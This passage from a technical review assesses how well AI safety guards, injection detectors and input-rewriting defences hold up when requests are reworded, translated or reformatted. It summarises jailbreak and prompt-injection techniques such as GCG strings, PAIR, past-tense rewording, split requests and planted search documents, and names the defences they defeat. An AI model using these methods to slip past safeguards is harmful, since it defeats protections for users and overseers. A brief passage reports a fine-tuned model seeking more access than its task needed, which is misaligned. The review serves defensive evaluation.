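| ShieldGemma 2B | 53.12 | 51.35 | 0.49 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 38.90 | 50.00 | 0.58 |

Rewording rarely made a guard flag a reply it had confidently passed. But for 36% to 75% of the replies it had confidently flagged, the guard passed at least one rewording.

The figures for unsafe replies are much less certain than those for safe ones. Pinneri and Louizos do not report how many replies each group contained, but 35.71% matches 5 out of 14 and 53.12% matches 17 out of 32, so some of the unsafe groups may have been that small. With 5 flips out of 14, the 95% interval runs from about 13% to 65%. By contrast, a rate of 0.06% requires more than 1,500 replies.

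Some rewordings probably also changed the meaning. On a standard collection of sentence pairs with human similarity ratings, only 64% of the pairs that Qwen accepted as equivalent were rated very similar. To raise that share above 90%, the researchers had to keep only Qwen's most confident judgements, which discarded 93% of the genuine matches. In one example, "Don't let anyone in" becomes the clearly milder "Prevent any unauthorized access", and the safety score rises from 0.21 to 0.90. If the model tends to soften what it rewords, that would explain why the table shows many flips from unsafe to safe and few the other way.

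### Training a guard to score rewordings alike

Pinneri and Louizos then fine-tuned each guard to give all rewordings of a reply the same score. This consistency training needs no human labels. For n rewordings with scores p₁ to pₙ, it picks a target t and minimises the average distance from it:

loss = (1/n) Σ |pᵢ − t|

The choice of target matters because a guard can become consistent by classifying everything as safe. When the target was the mean score, the guards shifted toward this and became less accurate on BeaverTails, a collection of replies with human safety labels.

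The alternative converts the scores to log-odds and checks whether they are skewed. The training target is the 25th percentile if a few rewordings score much safer than the rest, the 75th if a few score much less safe, and the 40th otherwise. Suppose five rewordings score 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.8 and 0.9. The guard would learn to pass all five if trained toward the mean, 0.52, but to flag all five if trained toward the 25th percentile, 0.3.

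With this target, accuracy on BeaverTails rose for five of the six guards, and the average gain across all six was 1.6 percentage points. Pinneri and Louizos also report that variability fell by about 58%. That figure comes from averaging the flip rates of the three score groups, so a handful of unsafe replies counts as much as a thousand or more safe ones.

The flip rate in a score group can also change when no verdict does. Temperature scaling, a standard correction that divides every log-odds by a constant, never moves a score across 0.5, but it cut ShieldGemma 2B's flip rate in the ambiguous group from 51% to 3% by moving replies between groups. Grouping replies by whether they score above or below 0.5 avoids this problem. The next table shows the percentage of replies with at least one flip, before and after consistency training.

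| Guard | Replies first flagged | Replies first passed |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 79.5 → 36.8 | 1.3 → 2.9 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 59.1 → 50.0 | 0.5 → 1.6 |
| Granite Guardian 3.1 2B | 67.4 → 46.8 | 4.3 → 3.6 |
| Granite Guardian 3.1 8B | 79.7 → 65.4 | 1.5 → 2.3 |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 63.6 → 33.8 | 0.8 → 3.6 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 59.4 → 35.7 | 1.1 → 1.8 |

Training made every guard more consistent on replies it had first flagged, but the average flip rate on those replies fell only from 68% to 45%. On replies first judged safe, five of the six guards flipped more often after training. Because most replies were first judged safe, the total number of flips may have risen for some guards.

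The researchers also tested styles absent from training: Shakespearean English, legal prose, melodrama and pirate talk. After training, flips in the confidently unsafe group fell for all six guards. In the confidently safe group, they rose from 6.47% to 10.04% for Llama Guard 8B, from 13.26% to 17.04% for Llama Guard 1B, and from 18.90% to 26.85% for Granite 8B. They fell for the other three guards, with the largest drop for Granite 2B, from 49.44% to 30.29%. Even before training, these styles caused far more false alarms than ordinary rewordings, which had flipped fewer than 1% of confidently safe replies.

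### Rewording or translating a request to an agent

Demirkiran and Ernstberger asked whether a guard's verdict on an action changes when only the user's request changes. They used 1,220 labelled actions (868 safe and 352 unsafe) taken by agents working on banking, messaging, travel and office tasks. The actions came from just 58 user requests.

Each request had six English versions: one with typos, one with different vocabulary, one terse, one polite and wordy, one casual, and one paraphrased by a person. Each also had translations into German, French, Turkish, Swahili and Amharic. The agent's log, the proposed action and the correct verdict stayed the same. Two language models checked that each version asked for the same task, and a person read all the versions except those in Swahili and Amharic, which nobody on the team could read.

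The researchers measured each guard's noise floor by changing only the whitespace. This changed 12.7% of the verdicts of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, so its raw flip rates would be badly misleading. They subtracted the noise floor from every guard's flip rate and averaged the result over the rewordings or languages tested. The table shows eight of the 19 guards.

| Guard | Flips from whitespace alone (%) | Extra flips from English rewording (points) | Extra flips from translation (points) |
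|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 1.7 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 0.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Nemotron 3.5 30B | 4.2 | 0.5 | 2.2 |
| Nemotron Nano 9B | 1.2 | 0.5 | 1.8 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano 4B | 3.8 | 1.4 | 3.9 |
| TS-Guard 7.6B | 4.5 | 1.4 | 3.4 |
| ShieldAgent 7B | 1.6 | 3.5 | 7.7 |

Rewording requests in English added at most 1.4 points to the share of verdicts that flipped for any general-purpose model. Translation had a larger effect on every guard that changed noticeably, and rarer languages had larger effects. Among the nine guards with fewer than 13 billion parameters, the average increase was 1.5 points for French and 4.4 for Amharic. The specialist agent guards, such as TS-Guard and ShieldAgent, were the most sensitive. ShieldAgent changed 12.1% of its verdicts when the request was in Swahili.

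The effect on errors differed between guards. With requests in Amharic, Nemotron 3.5 30B blocked 5.0 percentage points more of the safe actions, while Nemotron Nano 9B caught 7.4 points fewer of the unsafe ones. Recall fell significantly only in guards with fewer than 10 billion parameters. ShieldAgent improved on safe actions, blocking 44% of them in English and 4 to 8 points fewer in every other language.

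Some effects of English rewording are larger than the small averages indicate. Nemotron 3 Nano 4B changed 6.1% of its verdicts on the polite, wordy requests, only 2.3 points above its noise floor, but its false positive rate fell by 4.8 points. Many of the changes must have gone in the same direction, because random flips largely cancel out in an error rate. Subtracting a noise floor can therefore understate the practical effect of a rewording.

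Flips were also concentrated in a few requests. When the researchers translated one request for a Paris hotel into Turkish, TS-Guard blocked 92% of its 26 actions, up from 12%. An average over all 58 requests gives little idea of how translation affects the user who makes that one.

### Invariance without reading the request

Gemini 3.8 Flash was the most accurate and most consistent guard. It caught 97.7% of unsafe actions and blocked 1.2% of safe ones, and no rewording or translation changed more than one of its 3,660 verdicts (1,220 actions, each judged three times). When Demirkiran and Ernstberger removed the user's request and ran it again, all 3,660 verdicts on the original wording stayed the same.

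The guard was therefore invariant because the request did not affect its verdicts. This did no harm on this benchmark because the log contained enough information. In about 60% of the steps, most of the request's content words already appeared in the agent's own notes or earlier in the log. In other settings, the request may be the only way to tell a proper action from a harmful one. For example, a transfer to a new account is fine if the user asked for it but alarming if the agent is following instructions in an email. A developer who finds perfect invariance should also check that the verdict changes when the user asks for something different.

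### Single rewordings and whole sets

One study found that rewording could flip up to three quarters of flagged replies, and the other found that English rewording hardly mattered. Part of the gap comes from how they count flips. Demirkiran and Ernstberger count each rewording separately, while Pinneri and Louizos count a reply as flipped if any of its rewordings changes the verdict. Suppose each rewording has a 1% chance of flipping the verdict, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of ten does so is

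1 − 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 9.6%

If the same 1% of requests flipped every time, the figure for the whole set would stay at 1%. The concentration that Demirkiran and Ernstberger found suggests that the true value is between these two figures.

The difference in counting doesn't explain the whole gap. Each of ten independent rewordings would need a 4% to 13% chance of flipping the verdict for at least one to flip it in 36% to 75% of cases. The choice of which text to reword probably matters a good deal. Pinneri and Louizos reworded the text being judged, whereas Demirkiran and Ernstberger reworded one of several inputs and left the action unchanged. The highest rates in the reply study apply only to replies that the guard had originally flagged. Among replies it had originally passed, at least one rewording changed the verdict in 0.5% to 4.3% of cases.

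The guards also differ, since Pinneri and Louizos tested small ones released in 2024, while many of the agent guards were newer general-purpose models. Pinneri and Louizos also didn't subtract a noise floor, so some of their flips might also have occurred with only a change in whitespace. Neither study ran its test on the other's guards, so how much each difference contributes is unknown. Until someone does, the low figures for agent requests are not a good reason to trust a small guard that classifies replies.

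### Guards in other languages

The losses can be much larger for guards that classify the translated text itself. *Unlocking LLM Safeguards for Low-Resource Languages via Reasoning and Alignment* (2025) reports F1 scores for several guards on 100 simple unsafe prompts in six languages. Since every prompt is unsafe, each guard's score determines how many it caught.

| Guard | English | French | Chinese | Japanese | Hindi | Bengali |
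|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 98 | 88 | 85 | 82 | 88 | 61 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 98 | 94 | 90 | 90 | 93 | 91 |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 52 | 48 | 45 | 43 | 44 | 35 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 83 | 82 | 87 | 78 | 79 | 74 |
| GuardReasoner 3B | 97 | 96 | 95 | 91 | 95 | 85 |

The two Llama Guard models are equally good in English, but the smaller one misses 39 of the 100 Bengali prompts and the larger one misses 9. The set has no harmless prompts, so the table can't show whether a guard also raises more false alarms in Bengali.

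Guards trained for many languages vary less. *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026) reports that the F1 score of the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard on requests ranged from 84.8 to 89.3 across languages. Switching the guard from its strict to its loose setting lowered the average from 86.3 to 82.3, so the rule for turning its output into a verdict mattered about as much as the language. Judging replies appears harder. *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) reports an average F1 of 83.1 on replies in 17 languages, compared with 78.1 for the strongest earlier guard.

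These averages mostly cover widely used languages. *UbuntuGuard* (2026), a benchmark for African languages, found that every family of guards scored highest in English. It calls English results misleading because they do not carry over to languages with little training data.

According to *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), guards perform worse in other languages because their training didn't include examples that test the boundary between safe and unsafe in those languages, not because they can't reason in them. In *CREST* (2025), a guard's scores in rarer languages absent from its training were close to its scores in the languages it was trained on. A developer may therefore be able to cover many languages by training on a varied selection of them.

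Poor translation is another possible cause, as with Ivanova's Bashkir prompts. Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, studied this question for models' own refusals. They collected 1.9 million responses from 61 combinations of model and settings in ten languages, and fitted a statistical model borrowed from exam design:

P(safe) = σ(α[(θ + δ) − (β + γ + τ)])

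Here θ is the model's general robustness and δ is its adjustment for the language. The request's basic difficulty is β, the language's general difficulty is γ, and any extra difficulty of this request in this language is τ. The factor α measures how sharply the request separates robust models from weak ones.

Translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation in τ, although severe mistranslations accounted for some of the most extreme cases. English was the least safe language for 22 of the 61 combinations, including all 16 that used Grok models. Misunderstanding does not explain Grok's better results in other languages, because only 2.2% of its responses showed a failure to understand the request. A guard may fail for different reasons than a model's own refusals do, but these results suggest that poor translation should not be the default explanation.

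### Prompt-injection detectors

A prompt injection is an instruction, often hidden in a web page or email, meant to divert a model from its task. Injection detectors are usually small text classifiers, and many are sensitive to a text's format and source.

Shire and Kim (2026), in *PIDS-Bench*, tested seven detectors at fixed thresholds. On test data similar to its training data, one detector, a DeBERTa model they trained themselves, had an F1 of 0.988 and flagged only 1.2% of harmless texts. They then tried harmless texts about security, instructions or the behaviour of AI models. Finally, they changed the format of 333 of these texts in three ways: wrapping each text as a value in JSON (a common data format), padding it with other text, and adding an opening that resembled a system instruction. The table shows the percentage of harmless texts that each of five detectors flagged.

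| Detector | Security-related texts | Texts with a changed format |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa trained by Shire and Kim | 38.3 | 81.1 |
| ProtectAI | 21.6 | 45.3 |
| DeBERTa-PI | 80.4 | 100.0 |
| PromptGuard 2 | 15.2 | 33.2 |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 18.0 | 22.2 |

False alarms roughly doubled for three of the detectors. The increases are approximate because the two columns don't cover exactly the same texts. An added instruction could also make a few texts ambiguous. The texts were chosen to be difficult, so the rates would be lower in ordinary traffic. But agents routinely receive tool results in JSON, and a detector that reacts to the JSON wrapper could block much of their normal work.

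Changing the threshold would not have solved the problem. Shire and Kim trained each of three detectors five times and tried every threshold. No threshold kept F1 at 0.95 or above while flagging at most 10% of the security-related texts from public collections. In one run, the DeBERTa model gave 32% of all the security-related texts a score of at least 0.9, so most of its false alarms were far from the threshold. Adding similar harmless examples to the training data almost eliminated false alarms on texts the researchers had written themselves, but not on texts from public sources.

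Detectors can be equally confident when they miss attacks. In *Confidently Wrong*, Biswas (2026) set the threshold of each of three released detectors to flag 1% of ordinary harmless prompts, then kept it fixed for other kinds of attack. They missed between 1% and 97% of the attacks, depending on the detector and the kind of attack. Their average confidence in these mistakes, measured as 1 − p, where p is the estimated probability of an attack, was always between 0.99 and 1.00. All three detectors missed instructions inside a document that changed how the model should respond, such as an instruction to answer in another language.

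Calibration error is commonly averaged over all texts, which can hide such failures. One detector had a calibration error of 0.06 over all texts but 0.91 over attacks alone. The test contained 60 attacks and 778 harmless documents, so an error of 0.91 on the attacks adds only about 0.065 to the overall figure.

Fomin also tested released text classifiers on the collection of 18 datasets described in the section on probes. Llama Guard caught 97.4% of plainly harmful requests but only 28.9% of jailbreaks and 27.4% of injections hidden in other text, with a false positive rate of 3.0%. The categories contain different requests, so disguise may not explain the whole drop. Of two specialised injection detectors, ProtectAI's caught 8% of hidden injections, while Deepset's caught 99.8% of attacks but also flagged 82.4% of harmless texts.

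### Classifiers in deployed systems

Anthropic's constitutional classifiers block requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Developers train them on artificial examples generated from a written set of rules, called a constitution. The first version used separate classifiers for the user's input and the model's output. It refused 0.38% of production traffic and increased computation by 23%, according to *Constitutional Classifiers++*, which describes its successors.

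Reading input and output separately was a weakness, because attackers could split a request into harmless-looking pieces or have the model disguise its answer. Such reformatting also makes the protected model less useful to the attacker. Two attacks of this kind lowered Claude Opus 4's accuracy on a test of difficult science questions from 74.2% to 32.3% in one case and 49% in the other. The loss varied a lot, so an attacker may find a format that preserves more of the model's ability.

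Anthropic's answer was an exchange classifier, which reads the reply together with the request as the model writes it. An answer in coded language may look harmless by itself but not next to the instruction that set up the code. To reduce the cost, later versions first screen every exchange with something cheaper. In the production version, a linear probe on the model's activations does the screening and passes about 5.5% of traffic to a fine-tuned language model. The final score is a weighted average of the two:

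z = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

Anthropic paid people to search for attacks on each version. An attack counted as a serious vulnerability if it got sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight test questions.

| System | Relative cost | Attempts | Serious vulnerabilities | Production traffic refused (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 695,000 | 13 | 0.073 |
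| Exchange classifier | 150 | 226,000 | 2 | 0.038 |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 27.8 | 569,000 | 5 | 0.036 |
| Production version | 3.5 | 198,000 | 1 | 0.050 |

The reduction in compute is large and clear. Refusal rates are also low, and some of the refused requests were presumably harmful, so the share of traffic refused by mistake is even lower. The gain in robustness is harder to judge. The production version had the lowest rate of serious vulnerabilities, at 0.005 per thousand attempts, but that rate is based on a single successful attempt. Its 95% interval extends to about 0.028, above the 0.019 rate for the system with separate classifiers. The versions also protected different Claude models, and the payments and some of the test questions changed between versions.

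These attackers were free to reword, encode or translate their requests, so the tests come much closer to a worst case than a fixed set of paraphrases does. But the results pool everything they tried, so they don't show what share of harmful requests the classifier catches in each language or format. A developer would need those figures to know how well it handles users who make no effort to evade it. The nearest figure to recall comes from a fixed set of about 7,000 exchanges from earlier attackers. The best probe let about 1.4% of attacks in that set succeed, with its threshold set to refuse 0.1% of ordinary conversations. Google's results for its Gemini probes are more informative because Kramár and colleagues reported misses separately for long inputs, multi-turn attacks and narrative disguises.

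OpenAI also screens traffic in two stages, but its fast first stage looks for a topic, such as biology, rather than signs of an attack. A topic filter should be less sensitive to how politely or indirectly someone asks, but a request that disguises its subject could still get past it.

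## Rewriting the input and voting over several versions

A guard or probe has to classify every form of a request the same way, whereas an input-rewriting defence works only if rewording makes an attack fail while an honest request still works.

### Rewriting once

Jain and colleagues tested the simplest version, in which ChatGPT paraphrases the input once, in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*. They used the GCG attack, in which an optimiser searches for a nonsense string that makes the model comply when added to a harmful request. The table shows the percentage of attacks that succeeded.

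| Model | Request with string | Same, paraphrased | Request without string |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 79 | 5 | 5 |
| Guanaco-7B | 96 | 33 | 31 |
| Alpaca-7B | 96 | 88 | 95 |

Paraphrasing removed nearly all of the string's effect on Vicuna and Guanaco. It did little for Alpaca, which complied with 95% of harmful requests even without the string. Paraphrasing can restore a refusal that the string suppressed, but it can't make a model refuse what it would normally answer. Paraphrasing also lowered the quality of answers to harmless requests by 10% to 15%.

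A milder change, retokenisation, keeps the text but splits it into smaller tokens, such as "study" and "ing" for "studying". This cut the attack's success from 79% to 52% on Vicuna and from 95% to 52% on Guanaco, but not on a third model, Falcon. It also made plain harmful requests succeed slightly more often on Vicuna (11% instead of 6%), so the model's refusals seem to depend partly on normal tokenisation.

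Another option is to restore the prompt to a standard form, for instance by correcting its spelling or translating it into another language and back. *AdvBDGen* (2024), which studies hidden triggers planted during training, notes that translation can lose rare words but tends to preserve triggers that depend on meaning. *Round Trip Translation Defence against Large Language Model Jailbreaking Attacks* (2024) tested the defence's effect on harmless requests using only grade-school maths problems. *Defending LLMs against Jailbreaking Attacks via Backtranslation* (2024) works from the model's first answer instead. A language model guesses what request would have produced that answer, and the system refuses the original request if the protected model refuses the guessed one.

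### Voting over altered copies

Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023), in *SmoothLLM*, replaced the single paraphrase with a vote.

1. Make N copies of the prompt.
2. In each copy, replace a fixed share of the characters at random. At 10%, one copy of the Python question might read "How do I kiVl a Py#hon procexs?"
3. Have the model answer every copy, and use an automatic judge to mark each answer as a successful jailbreak or not.
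4. Return a random answer from the majority.

Without the defence, GCG succeeded on 98% of requests to Vicuna and 51% of those to Llama 2. With more than six copies, both rates fell below 1%. SmoothLLM also halved the success rate of PAIR on Vicuna and GPT-4. In PAIR, another language model keeps rewriting the request in fluent English. But the defence reduced accuracy. With 5% of characters changed and 20 copies, Llama 2's score on questions about everyday physical tasks fell from 76.7% to 70.3%.

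Robey and colleagues report avoiding such losses on an instruction-following test by using the copies only for the vote and then answering the original prompt. However, under their written rule, the model answers the original prompt whenever the vote comes out safe, even if that prompt is an attack that failed on the copies. The version they tested therefore presumably worked differently.

*Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (Ji, Hou and colleagues, 2024) keeps the vote but replaces the random character changes with seven kinds of rewrite: spelling correction, past tense, synonyms, translation, summary, paraphrase and conversion to markdown. A small trained network chooses the rewrites for each prompt. The table gives results for Vicuna-13B. "Fixed" attacks were prepared against the undefended model, and "adapted" attacks were run directly against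 the defence. The AutoDAN attack starts with handwritten jailbreaks and evolves them through repeated variation and selection.

| Defence | PAIR, fixed (%) | PAIR, adapted (%) | AutoDAN, fixed (%) | AutoDAN, adapted (%) | Instructions followed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 76 | 100 | 90 | 46.8 |
| Single paraphrase | 36 | 70 | 50 | 60 | 29.8 |
| SmoothLLM, random characters | 46 | 48 | 56 | 56 | 18.7 |
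| Vote over spell-checked copies | 52 | 68 | 50 | 84 | 42.9 |
| Vote over summaries | 28 | 38 | 28 | 46 | 29.1 |
| Semantic smoothing, chosen rewrites | 20 | 34 | 26 | 42 | 44.2 |

A single paraphrase gave little protection when PAIR ran against the defence, with attacks succeeding on 70% of requests, compared with 76% without a defence. It looks more useful against fixed PAIR prompts. Semantic smoothing had the best balance of safety and quality, though adapted attacks succeeded on a third or more of requests. Its network had been trained on PAIR prompts, which gave it an advantage in the PAIR test, and each rate comes from only 50 requests. Semantic smoothing also reduced quality more on Llama 2, where the share of instructions followed fell from 44.7% to 31.1%.

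### The arithmetic of a majority

Suppose a system makes nine copies and each has probability p of leading to a safe answer. The majority is safe if at least five copies are:

P(majority safe) = Σ C(9, t) pᵗ (1 − p)⁹⁻ᵗ, summed over t = 5 to 9

Here C(9, t) is the number of ways to choose t copies out of nine. Voting makes the more likely outcome even more likely. If p is 0.8, the majority is safe with probability 0.98. If p is 0.4, that probability is only 0.27, which is worse than the 0.4 from using one copy.

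The formula assumes that the nine outcomes are independent and have the same p. Fresh random changes to one fixed prompt give independent outcomes, and the proof in SmoothLLM relies on this. But p can differ between prompts, and a developer usually knows only its average over many requests. Copies of one request share its subject, intent and framing, so across a set of requests they tend to be safe or unsafe together. The next table shows three sets of requests in which a single copy is safe 80% of the time on average.

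| Mix of requests | One copy safe | Majority of nine safe |
|---|---|---|
| p is 0.8 for every request | 0.80 | 0.98 |
| p is 0.95 for three quarters and 0.35 for the rest | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| p is 1 for four fifths and 0 for the rest | 0.80 | 0.80 |

Putting the average into the formula would give 0.98 in all three cases, although voting helps only in the first.

*Breaking the Assumptions* (Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy, 2026) reports outcomes like those in the last row. The paper tests Erase-and-Check, a related defence that deletes text from the end of the prompt and runs a safety filter on each shortened version. In all 1,800 records, the filter judged either every version safe or every version unsafe. The paper also reports that the votes in semantic smoothing clustered at the extremes.

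### What SmoothLLM's guarantee assumes

SmoothLLM comes with a formula for the probability that it stops an attack. The formula assumes that the attack is a string added to the end of the request, and that the attack fails on a copy exactly when random replacement changes at least k of the string's characters.

The average attack prompt for Llama 2 had 168 characters, 95 of them in the added string. Replacing 10% of the prompt changes up to 16 characters. If k is 5, the formula gives each copy about a 0.99 probability of stopping the attack, so the vote almost never fails. If it takes 20 changed characters to stop the attack, no copy can stop it and the guarantee doesn't apply.

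Real attacks do not stop working at an exact number of changes, so *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) allows a small share of copies to remain jailbroken even after k changes. This assumption is more plausible, but the guarantee still covers only added strings and character changes.

The guarantee doesn't cover role-play frames, synonyms, translations or requests spread over several turns. These have no added string to damage, and changing a few letters rarely alters their meaning. The guarantee also doesn't cover harmful requests that the model would answer without an added string.

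### Attacks in ordinary language

A paraphraser can't reliably reproduce a nonsense string, but it is supposed to preserve meaning, so it should keep a role-play frame, a false claim of authority or indirect wording.

Paraphrasing doesn't always remove even nonsense strings. When Ji and colleagues examined 100 paraphrased GCG prompts, the string had vanished in only 17. In the other 83, the paraphraser had turned it into a readable instruction, such as a request to answer in code or in a cheerful tone. Most of these attacks still failed, so the exact characters mattered more than the instruction that replaced them.

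Summaries can remove more of a prompt's framing. In one example from the same study, the original prompt set a crime in a fictional world where it was legal. The summary left out the claim that the crime was legal but kept the story and the demand that the response open with a compliant sentence.

Recent tests of these defences on fluent attacks are mostly unfavourable. Pratap and colleagues ran 100 jailbreak prompts from public sources on six open models with 14 to 35 billion parameters. On average, 13.3% succeeded without a defence, 15.2% with SmoothLLM and 16.0% with semantic smoothing. Differences this small could be due to chance, and four of the models refused every prompt even without a defence. Success on Phi-4 rose from 24% to 38% with SmoothLLM, but this was one of 30 comparisons, so it is only weak evidence that the defence does harm. Still, the results showed no sign of the protection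 seen against GCG. The prompts were not adapted to the defences, so an attacker who adapted them might do better.

The same study tested self-denoising, which hides 30% of the tokens in each copy of the prompt, asks the model to fill the gaps, and then takes a vote. Attack success fell from 56% to 28% on Granite 4.1 but rose from 24% to 36% on Phi-4. The method is probably weak because the most natural way to fill the gaps in a role-play prompt is to restore the role-play.

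*SoK* (2025), a comparison of jailbreak defences, found that SmoothLLM reduced GCG's success on Llama-3-8B from 13% to 2%, but average success over nine attacks rose from 23.7% to 30.3%. The increase came from one multi-turn attack, whose success rose from 22.7% to 89.3%. Average success over the other eight barely changed, from 23.8% without SmoothLLM to 23.0% with it.

Paraphrasing also failed against a multi-turn persuasion attack in *Before the Script, Set the Stage* (2026), where the attack's success rate on GLM-4.7 rose from 70.0% to 76.8%. In the same experiment, a filter that blocked nothing changed the rate by half a percentage point, so small differences in these results are noise.

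Results are more mixed for instructions hidden in emails. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested paraphrasing on two Gemini 1.5 models against three attacks prepared in advance.

| Attack | Gemini 1.5 Flash (%) | Gemini 1.5 Pro (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Actor Critic | 97.6 → 1 | 98.2 → 0 |
| Beam Search | 84.4 → 0 | 99.4 → 0.8 |
| TAP | 82.4 → 40 | 87.8 → 36.4 |

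Shi and colleagues describe the success rate as close to zero across all attacks, but TAP still succeeded more than a third of the time. TAP and Actor Critic both produce natural language, so fluency doesn't guarantee that an injected instruction survives. Shi and colleagues also warn that small adaptations can defeat many defences that do well against fixed attacks.

An attacker can prepare for paraphrasing by optimising one text against several paraphrases at once. *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* (2026) did this with documents planted to appear in search results, against a defence that paraphrased the user's question. On one dataset, the planted document reached the top five results for 79.1% of questions, compared with 69.8% without paraphrasing.

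### When the rewriter fails

The rewriter is usually a language model with its own safety training, so it may refuse to paraphrase a harmful request. This can help because the protected model then never receives the attack. But a rewriter that is stricter than the protected model will also block legitimate requests.

The rewriting model sometimes returns something other than a paraphrase. In Jain and colleagues' tests, ChatGPT occasionally answered a harmless prompt instead of paraphrasing it, and Vicuna, which received that answer as its prompt, thanked the user for the information. GPT-4o, used as a paraphraser in *From Insight to Exploit* (2025), kept returning an unrelated sentence about its training data until the researchers rewrote its instructions.

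Rewriting a request can also make it more dangerous. Semantic smoothing puts some copies into the past tense, but past-tense wording is itself an attack. In *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024) raised the success rate of harmful requests to GPT-4o from 1% to 88% by trying up to 20 past-tense versions of each. A past-tense copy may therefore produce an answer that the original wording would not have, and that answer would count in the vote.

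The input text can also influence the model that rewrites it. Jain and colleagues found a string that made a Llama 2 paraphraser reproduce all ten tokens of a planned attack. Their search needed access to the paraphraser's weights, which an outside attacker may lack. Even so, *Smoothed Embeddings for Robust Language Models* (2025) points out that adding a second model means defending that model too.

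### Delay, code and quotations

The protected model can't start until the paraphrase is finished, whereas a guard can check the input while the model is answering. Voting multiplies the computation. Semantic smoothing with seven copies needs seven rewrites, seven answers and seven judgements, or 21 model calls instead of one. Running the copies in parallel shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the computation. SmoothLLM needs no rewriting model, but *Single-pass Detection of Jailbreaking Input in Large Language Models* (2025) notes that a version with a guard model as judge still takes about ten passes plus the extra model.

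Rewriting is least suitable when the exact text matters. Random character changes can break a computer program. A spelling corrector may fix the mistake a user is asking about, and a paraphraser may alter a quotation that the user wants checked. Shi and colleagues found no loss of quality when Gemini summarised paraphrased emails, but a summary needs only the gist. They expect greater losses on prompts with many details.

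Jain and colleagues suggest rewriting only the prompts that a detector flags. This would leave most harmless requests unchanged, but also any attack the detector misses. A developer could instead exempt code blocks and quotations from rewriting, but an attacker could then put the harmful string inside one.

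## What an adequate test across wordings and formats requires

A developer who calls an intervention robust to rewording could mean that it works for ordinary users who phrase the same request differently, that it works in formats not used to build or tune it, or that it holds up against people trying to defeat it. Evidence for one of these claims can be very weak evidence for another. SmoothLLM, for example, stopped nearly all fixed nonsense strings but gave no clear protection against the fluent jailbreaks that Pratap and colleagues collected. The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* advise developers to begin by writing down what their safeguards must prevent, which attackers they have in mind and what they assume about those attackers.

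| Claim | Inputs to test | Figure to report |
|---|---|---|
| Stable under ordinary variation | Rewordings, typos and layouts that real users produce | Average error rates, and flips beyond the noise floor |
| Stable under unseen formats | Whole kinds of change that played no part in building or tuning | Error rates for each kind of change, including the worst |
| Resistant to an adaptive attacker | Inputs that people or programs find by searching against this defence | Share of requests defeated within a stated budget |

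### Altering the requests

If a rewording changes what the user is asking for, the test may count a correct change of verdict as a failure. Demirkiran and Ernstberger guarded against this with simple rules, applied before anyone judged the meaning. Each version had to keep names, dates and amounts unchanged, and could not add words suggesting urgency, permission or a wider task. A person then read 580 versions, rejecting none and repairing one. These were everyday requests to an assistant, though, and disguised harmful requests probably need more human checking.

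The original requests need checking too. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, examined a published set of 160 "harmful" prompts and found one that asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Of ten prompts about political activities, they thought only one clearly broke the policy it was supposed to break. A model that answers the others hasn't failed, so counting those answers as failures inflates its measured failure rate.

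An adequate test has to apply every change to harmless requests as well as harmful ones, because otherwise a filter can pass by detecting the change itself. The harmless versions also help explain a failure. Luo and colleagues put both kinds of request inside wrappers, and their results imply that the average score fell by about 0.22 for harmful requests but rose by about 0.03 for harmless ones. A lower threshold would have solved the problem if both had fallen by 0.22, but the wrappers brought the two groups' scores closer together.

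To test unseen formats, a developer has to hold out whole families of changes. If the developer tunes a filter on eight paraphrases of each request and tests it on two more, the last two will probably resemble the first eight, especially if the same language model wrote them all. Tuning on typos and paraphrases, then testing on translations and role-play, is a much harder test. The classifier that Luo and colleagues trained to predict successful attacks lost a little accuracy on an unseen type of wrapper, but on WildJailbreak its AUROC was only 0.725.

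A test should also vary settings that an operator can change, such as whether reasoning is on. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on medical advice, three quarters of it harmful, and tested whether the model would seek more resources or access than its task needed. Compared with a version trained only on correct advice, it gave the safe answer 30.4 percentage points less often with reasoning off, but only 1.2 points less often with reasoning on, which was within the noise. The experiment studied fine-tuning rather than an inference-time intervention, but a steering test that uses only one reasoning setting could miss an equally large difference.

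### Placebos, baselines and fixed thresholds

According to *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026), rerunning an unchanged language-model judge moved a benchmark's total score by about a point but changed the outcome for 21.2% of prompts. A stable average therefore doesn't show that individual verdicts are stable, and if 20% of verdicts change after prompts are reworded, those changes may be entirely noise.

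A repeated run measures randomness in the model's answers, while a whitespace placebo also captures sensitivity to trivial changes in the tokens. For a role-play wrapper, a better placebo is neutral text of about the same length, which shows whether the role-play or just the extra text causes a failure. Repeated runs also test whether the confidence intervals are wide enough. Kaplan had 40 versions of two models answer every question twice and compared the results. On one set of questions, the 95% interval for the difference excluded zero in 2 of the 40 comparisons, the number expected by chance. If 10 had excluded zero, the intervals would have been too narrow.

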